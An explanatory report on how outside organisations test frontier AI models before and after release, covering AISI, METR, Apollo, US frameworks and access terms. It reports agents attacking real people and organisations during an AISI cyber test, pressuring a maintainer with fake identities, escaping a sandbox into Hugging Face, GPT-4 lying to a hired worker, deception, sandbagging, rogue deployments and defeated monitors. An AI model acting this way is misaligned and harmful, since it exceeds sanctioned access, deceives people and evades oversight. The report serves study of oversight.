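AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing network with a new one. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

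In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. That rate is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, and the conditions were unlike those in Anthropic's public products.

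Several choices by the testers contributed:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.
- It had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.
- A faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope.
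- No system was monitoring the test for this kind of behaviour while it ran.

AISI had given the agents the access they used, so they did not break out of their sandbox. The faulty prompt only partly explains their behavior, since agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI said it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

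The first unsanctioned actions happened on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as warning that detection after the fact would not be enough.

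*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated versions of the original task to examine whether the model could be excused because it thought the people were part of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

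Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better if it recognises a test. These results suggest that a model may also behave worse because it wrongly concludes that it is being tested, and it could make this mistake in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In September, however, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

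### Running tests safely

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most evaluation activity. Testers now had to justify giving internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI had also started monitoring tests as they run and had reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. In its incident report, it said it planned to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

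These changes assume that the model's good behaviour is not a sufficient safeguard. AISI (2026) likewise wrote later that month that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

AI developers had similar problems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused some research work after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The pause covered work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. Some of it resumed under tighter controls, but a significant amount was still on hold. 1430 KASI's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted internet access in its internal evaluations after its models targeted government websites and behaved dangerously in other ways.

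Smaller organisations that run tests also face this risk. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents did not gain access to private data.

Tighter controls can make a test less informative. An agent that can't download a program it needs may fail at an attack that a criminal with an internet connection could carry out, so its score would be too low. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the necessary tools and websites into a closed network. They then have to check that the copies work and look real enough that the agent doesn't treat the exercise as a game.

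## How outside organisations came to test models before release

A developer that tests its own model picks the tasks, scores the runs and decides whether the result should delay a release it has already paid for. Outside evaluators are other organisations that test a model or review the developer's own risk assessment, and they have less reason to want a low score on dangerous capabilities. In the best-known early case, in March 2023, a small nonprofit team tested GPT-4 and Claude. By December 2026 the British and American governments had testing bodies, and Illinois required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But US law still let a company release a model without outside testing.

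### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Some checked whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. ARC Evals, the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether it could self-proliferate. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude and published an account of both tests on 17 March 2023.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this agent, running on a rented computer with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included:

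- running a phishing attack on a particular person;
- installing an open-source language model on a new server;
- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- making sensible plans, including spotting its own weak points;
- hiring people to do small jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for finding casual workers.

The TaskRabbit job became famous. In the short version in OpenAI's report, GPT-4 asks a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. GPT-4 reasons that it should not reveal that it is one, says that it has a vision impairment, and gets the answer. A reader could easily conclude that the model devised the whole scheme and that the scheme worked.

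ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the full sequence, and the model did much less of it than the short version suggests.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Decide to hire a person to get around CAPTCHAs | The researchers, in the prompt |
| Supply a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card with $250 | The researchers |
| Write the job description, offer $20 and choose a worker | GPT-4 |
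| Click, type and take screenshots in the browser | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Think of asking the same worker for help when a CAPTCHA blocked the login page | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's plan to ask a copy of itself |
| Invent the vision impairment | GPT-4 |
| Get past the final CAPTCHA | Nobody, because it had timed out |

The worker solved one CAPTCHA from a screenshot, but the website then showed another. By the time GPT-4 had collected the second answer, left a five-star review and added a 10% tip, the puzzle had expired. The researcher did not want to bother the worker again and ended the run.

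ARC Evals had deliberately helped GPT-4 to explore abilities just beyond what models could do alone. That is a reasonable way to look for early warnings, but it makes the episode poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do unaided. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out the heavy human help but still concludes that the incident "proved that the model already possessed a competency for social manipulation". One white lie to a paid worker whose question came with a laughing emoji doesn't prove much about skill. It is better evidence of disposition, because nobody had told GPT-4 to deceive the worker, although giving it a fake name may have hinted at it.

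The worker never agreed to take part in an experiment. ARC Evals ran its next set of tests, the 12 tasks it published later in 2023, under stricter rules. *Managing risks of our own work* explains that staff had to stop a run if the agent was about to contact someone who had not consented, and that a researcher played the part of any human the agent needed. Staff also approved every action the agent took on the web. The document acknowledges another side effect of the earlier tests, which is that Auto-GPT's developer said the description of them in OpenAI's report had been an inspiration for the program, a popular tool for turning language models into agents.

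On its main question, ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI had given ARC several early versions but not the released one, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Both improvements were relevant to factors that had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

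### From ARC Evals to METR

Later in 2023, ARC Evals left ARC to become a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Donations pay for most of METR's work, and it accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The second report appeared in August 2024, nearly 17 months after the first. METR then published several a year, ending with one on Claude Opus 5.5.

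A partnership did not always produce findings before a model's release. METR published its report on GPT-5 on launch day, but published its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months after the model's public release. The Claude report could still inform the next release, but it came too late to justify delaying Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Developers also began to run this kind of test themselves. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI gave its model replication tasks, such as renting cloud computing and getting an open-source language model to run on it. GPT-4o finished none of them in 100 trials, though it managed some of the steps. OpenAI also ran machine-learning tasks written by METR, an outside evaluator, and the model failed all ten attempts.

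METR wrote the other three reports without help from the companies involved. All three covered Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. For *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR tested a copy of the model hosted by another company. On tasks requiring autonomy, V3 did about as well as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worse than OpenAI's o1. A few months later, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were roughly level with the best models of late 2024.

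Outsiders can test an open model without anyone's permission, and the developer has no chance to edit the results. But they can start only after release, when people may already have copies. If METR had found a serious danger in V3, it could have warned people to prepare, but DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

### Britain and the United States set up institutes

Governments had reasons to test models themselves rather than leave it all to nonprofits. They hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they have to deal with the consequences if a model helps someone carry out an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Leading developers have let it test their models before release, but only voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security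 Institute tests*). The institute also helps fund METR, an outside evaluator.

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

The two governments first used this arrangement together on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1 and published the results in December. The technical report on the Claude tests, by US AISI (2024), covers hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. It includes the instructions for the AI model that graded some of the answers, so other researchers could examine the method. But it appeared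 four weeks after the model's release, too late for their scrutiny to affect the launch.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the centre's work shifted towards technical standards and threats to national security, including those from foreign models. It continued to test models from American companies under voluntary agreements.

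### Evaluators with a speciality

Other organisations concentrate on one kind of risk. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, advised against releasing it, even within Anthropic, because it deceived people so often. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to a fault, later corrected, that made the model too ready to follow harmful instructions.

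Apollo's advice was useful because it came while Anthropic was still training the model. If Apollo had tested only the finished version, it might have found less to object to, but it would also have had less chance to change anything. The results of an early test may not apply to the model that people eventually use, a problem ARC also had with GPT-4. A developer can get the benefits of both early and late testing by asking for one test during training and another at the end.

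SecureBio, a nonprofit, specialises in biological risks, including whether a model can help people solve practical problems in virology. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites its work as an example of outsiders testing versions of a model that lack the usual restrictions.

The company Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for developers, and its work shows that hiring a specialist can also add a risk. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that Irregular misconfigured a test environment and accidentally gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems. Anthropic had disclosed the same type of mistake a week earlier, and AISI's tests had targeted real people in July, so neither private nor public evaluators had solved containment.

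### A voluntary test for hacking

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework to test whether advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. Companies could choose whether to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August.

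The administration did not publish the framework. From people familiar with it and other press reports, Nolan pieced together the main terms:

- It covers closed models with leading abilities that pose a risk to national security, though a source said officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible.
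- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review.
- The model stays in a secure environment during that time, with limits on access even for the company's own staff.

The June order had also put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models count, and allowed the method to remain classified.

The limit on staff access covers a period that most proposals for testing before release ignore, the weeks or months in which a company already uses the model itself. Agents can cause damage in that period too. Asking for a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what people will use, but a company that learns of a serious fault three weeks before launch has little time to retrain the model.

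The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. That is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when a developer can't take back the weights people have downloaded. A voluntary American review would probably attract few Chinese developers, but American companies release open models too. Some of them worried that customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval.

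The secrecy drew criticism from several sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public and had co-sponsored a bill to make that happen.

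The government has good reason to keep some details of its review secret. Developers who know the exact tasks can train models on them, and details of a hacking test might help hackers. But officials could publish the level of ability that would worry them, and what happens when a model reaches it, without revealing any of the tasks. Unless they do, outsiders can't tell whether a model that went through the review passed a demanding test or an easy one.

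### Who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan, citing Politico, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI.

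The security argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software puts everyone who runs that software at risk, and a government may want to fix its own systems before more people get access. But testing in sequence can leave no time for a second test before release. If American reviewers took their full 30 days and the company launched on schedule, AISI would not get the model until launch day. That would be a considerable loss, because AISI has more money than its American counterpart and a longer record of publishing difficult findings.

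*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story published on 12 October, cited a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request. Companies could again share models with AISI early without displeasing the White House. Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had commented by then. Throughout the dispute, Britain had no law to invoke and depended on the goodwill of the companies and Washington for access.

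### The White House accord

On 29 September, between the request and its reported reversal, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. CCTV News' *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor models and prevent them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
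2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside body assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board checks that the company has dealt with every problem found.

The companies also agreed to watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to develop common standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) add that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

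The accord's promise of an outside auditor still adds to the August framework, which concerned government tests. The auditor would examine a company's controls all year, including while staff use an unreleased model. But the accord leaves each company to find its own auditor, and a company that pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after AI agents had broken into real systems.

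### CAISSI moves closer to the president

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed. The American testing body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was filling in as director. CAISSI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

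Officials at the centre were also starting to answer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior officials would move there. They would work under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

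Critics feared that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Supporters thought that being close to the president might bring the centre more influence and money, which it badly needed. Nobody had produced evidence of an altered finding, but the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations by August, before most of these changes, and Congress had begun to ask why. If the centre published its methods and results, as it did in 2024, outsiders would have some chance of noticing political interference; otherwise they would have to take its findings on trust, even if it were fully independent.

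### What the law requires

Rules on outside assessment cover both testers, who examine the model, and compliance auditors, who check whether the company did what it promised or what the law requires. Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards if a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The company runs the tasks, gets 20% and adds no safeguards. An auditor finds that it ran the test, recorded the score and followed its policy. An outside tester gives the same model ten times as many tokens and gets 45%, so the model needed the safeguards even though the company passed its audit.

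A test can also miss things that an audit would catch. If the company's own test had given the model a score of 45% and the company had released the model without the safeguards, a tester might confirm the ability without learning that the company had broken its own rule.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). It allows exceptions, for instance when a company has searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

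Illinois's SB 315 deals mainly with auditing, requiring large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party each year to check that they comply with its safety framework requirements. Its only requirement on testing is that developers publish their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. California's SB 53 has a similar disclosure rule and also requires large developers to report how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new model, but it does not require an audit.

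| Arrangement | What outsiders do | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Test the model, with some exceptions | Companies that sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit compliance once a year | Large frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | Nothing compulsory; the developer discloses how it used them | Large frontier developers |
| UK institute | Tests models, often before release | Developers that agree |
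| US hacking framework (August 2026) | Government officials test the model for up to 30 days | Developers that agree |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Assess whether internal controls work | Six companies, with no penalty for failing to |

Vague policies weaken these rules too. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for it when it is "available and feasible", so a company could skip outside testing of a particular model and probably still satisfy an auditor in Illinois. Yearly audits are also slow for this industry. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only three months after Opus 4.5, so one audit could cover several models that people had been using for months.

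## What outside evaluators need, and the terms they have worked under

Few outside evaluators have any legal right to see an unreleased model, so most work on whatever terms the developer accepts. Those terms can affect the result as much as the choice of tasks. An evaluator who gets a model for four days with its refusals switched on will probably find less than one who gets an unrestricted copy for a month. If both report finding no dangerous ability, the second report is much more reassuring, but readers need to know the terms to recognize the difference.

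### What the two sides have to settle

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Knowing how a developer trained and tested a model helps an outside evaluator interpret its score. If a model fails a set of virology questions, it matters whether the developer removed virology papers from its training data and whether the developer's own team got a higher score with a different setup. Evaluators who know how the developer ran its tests can also look for what those tests missed.

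Outside evaluators have often had little time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If testers discover on the third day that a faulty prompt spoiled half their runs, they have little chance to repeat them. The longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues consider last more than 20 working days, which is enough time to design tests for a particular model. But long evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

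Developers also worry about leaks. The probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator with an unrestricted model could misuse it, and one who works with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Outsiders may also attack the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a system that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers can limit the danger by giving access through a restricted interface, or by letting evaluators read the most sensitive documents only in the developer's offices.

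METR refuses fees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks more broadly that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Finally, the evaluator and the company need to agree on who controls publication. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system misses 30% of harmful actions in a test. If the company has a veto, it can keep the whole finding secret. If it can only redact confidential details, it might remove the 30% figure, but the evaluator can still write that the monitoring has serious gaps. Readers would then have to take the evaluator's word for it, and they should know that. The evaluator therefore also needs the right to say that the company removed evidence and that the conclusion depends on it.

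### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some of the internal workings, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
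| AL3, white-box | See all the internal workings and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

A success is good evidence at any level, so the levels differ mainly in how much a failure can show.

A developer can make black-box access more useful by turning off its filters and supplying a version of the model trained without refusals. The model's written reasoning may also show whether it was unable to do a task or declined to. This is enough to find many faults in a model's safeguards, but the evaluator has to estimate rare abilities from samples. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the correct one-word answer to a question about a pathogen, it will fail all of ten independent attempts 82% of the time. An evaluator with grey-box access can read the 2% directly, and so can say with more confidence how close the model is to a threshold.

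Neither level lets an evaluator test well for a model that deliberately underperforms, or for what a thief could do by stealing the model and retraining it. An evaluator needs to fine-tune the model to test for these. Taylor and colleagues, for example, restored the hidden abilities of sandbagging models by fine-tuning them on a single correct example. Only AL3 can therefore support a strong claim that a model lacks an ability, and even then someone may later find a better way to elicit it.

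The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. It allows current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If regulators accept that reading, a company could comply by offering black-box access and minimal information. Charnock and colleagues think the standards may change.

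### Three engagements on different terms

Three METR engagements in 2026 show how much the terms can vary. The first was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

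The second was a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on whether the company's models might cause serious harm by pursuing their own aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no investigation of their own.

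METR had far more information for the third, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work on it for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

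| | Pilot with four companies | Review of the misalignment section | Assessment of AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Evidence METR saw | Internal models and non-public information from each company | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and interviews |
| Company's power over publication | Could redact its own information and leave without anyone announcing it, but could not veto the industry report | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
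| What the company removed | Some supporting details; METR flagged only redactions it considered highly relevant | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Main conclusion | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust | Catastrophic risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |

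An industry report can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true, because a company can withdraw without readers being told. Suppose five companies join, and the one with the weakest monitoring leaves after reading its private assessment. The published report would describe the other four, and readers would not know that a fifth had taken part. METR disclosed the exit option and acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections, but it did not need their approval for the final text.

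Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, unlike the others, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. But they had seen only evidence that Anthropic chose to write down. They called that evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The veto did not stop them from publishing these criticisms, but readers can't know what they might have written without it.

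In the November assessment, by contrast, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a respectable reason, particularly in a report about AI development going too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

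The missing evidence matters because the results can be interpreted in more than one way. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate from benchmark scores fell from 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. An outside specialist might have favoured a different interpretation, but would have needed to see the evidence.

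### From one model to a whole company

The earlier evaluations mostly tested one model shortly before its release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company periodically instead, and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry.

Internal use is the main reason for the change. A company may run agents on a model for months before releasing it, and if the model is never released, a test tied to release never happens. The danger also depends on what the company allows those agents to do. An agent that can only read code is less dangerous than one that can switch off the system monitoring it. An evaluator who sends prompts from outside can't tell what permissions the company has granted.

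METR now proposes that developers and evaluators investigate three subjects together. The first is incidents inside the company, including whether training may have suppressed signs of worse behaviour. The second is whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and the third is how much automation speeds up the growth of AI capabilities.

Outside evaluators need to see a company from the inside to assess it well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock and colleagues, September 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee would, usually while working in its offices. Regulators in nuclear power, banking and meat production already use on-site inspections.

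METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They spent six days at OpenAI, but could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

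Charnock and colleagues want something more permanent. They recommend that evaluators:

- work continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and get a reason whenever the company refuses a request;
- examine the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models are aligned at every stage of development;
- publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keeping control of the text while the company has a narrow right to remove sensitive information;
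- take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if that fails.

The company would make a senior employee accountable for its response and publish a plan listing the recommendations it will adopt. On-site work lets a company keep sensitive files on its own computers, but evaluators will come across secrets that have nothing to do with their assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor.

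Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors, but evaluators could see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

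Six METR staff received desks, company equipment and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The EconoTimes article also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Tests will be difficult to repeat if only six people outside the company can see the data.

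METR published principles for this kind of work the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under its approach to transparency, METR can disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The November assessment includes these disclosures, and outsiders know how much is missing from it only because of them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact, but in that assessment Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Better access therefore gives the evaluator a sounder basis for its conclusions while making the public more dependent on its judgement. Developers could improve these terms by letting a second organisation examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own conclusion, or by releasing the redacted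 material after a fixed period, once it is of little use to competitors.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and authority.

Gyges discusses METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. METR's free use of models is also worth a great deal of money, even if it takes no cash.

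The argument about donations is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR was once part of, and later funded a programme at the research organisation RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money given to RAND to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

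METR's reliance on good relations with the companies it assesses may matter more than any of these problems, and METR acknowledged that it affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a reader choosing between them would have wanted. METR stands by its conclusions.

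METR's record with Anthropic is mixed evidence of its independence. METR has publicly criticised the company several times, over automated research as well as in the October review. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Yet each time METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low. That may well have been true, but these cases can't show what METR would do if it thought the risk was high and Anthropic wanted to go ahead, which is when independence would matter most.

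The complaint about staffing is hard to dispute. Gyges puts METR at about 35 people, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time to cover one question at one company. METR could not keep up with everything else Anthropic was doing, let alone with OpenAI, Google and Meta. More evaluators would help, and so would having each one specialize in a single subject.

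Gyges is also right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank supervisor works for the government, and a bank can't send its supervisors away because it dislikes their findings. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Ending it would be embarrassing now that Anthropic has announced it publicly, but that restrains the company less than a law would.

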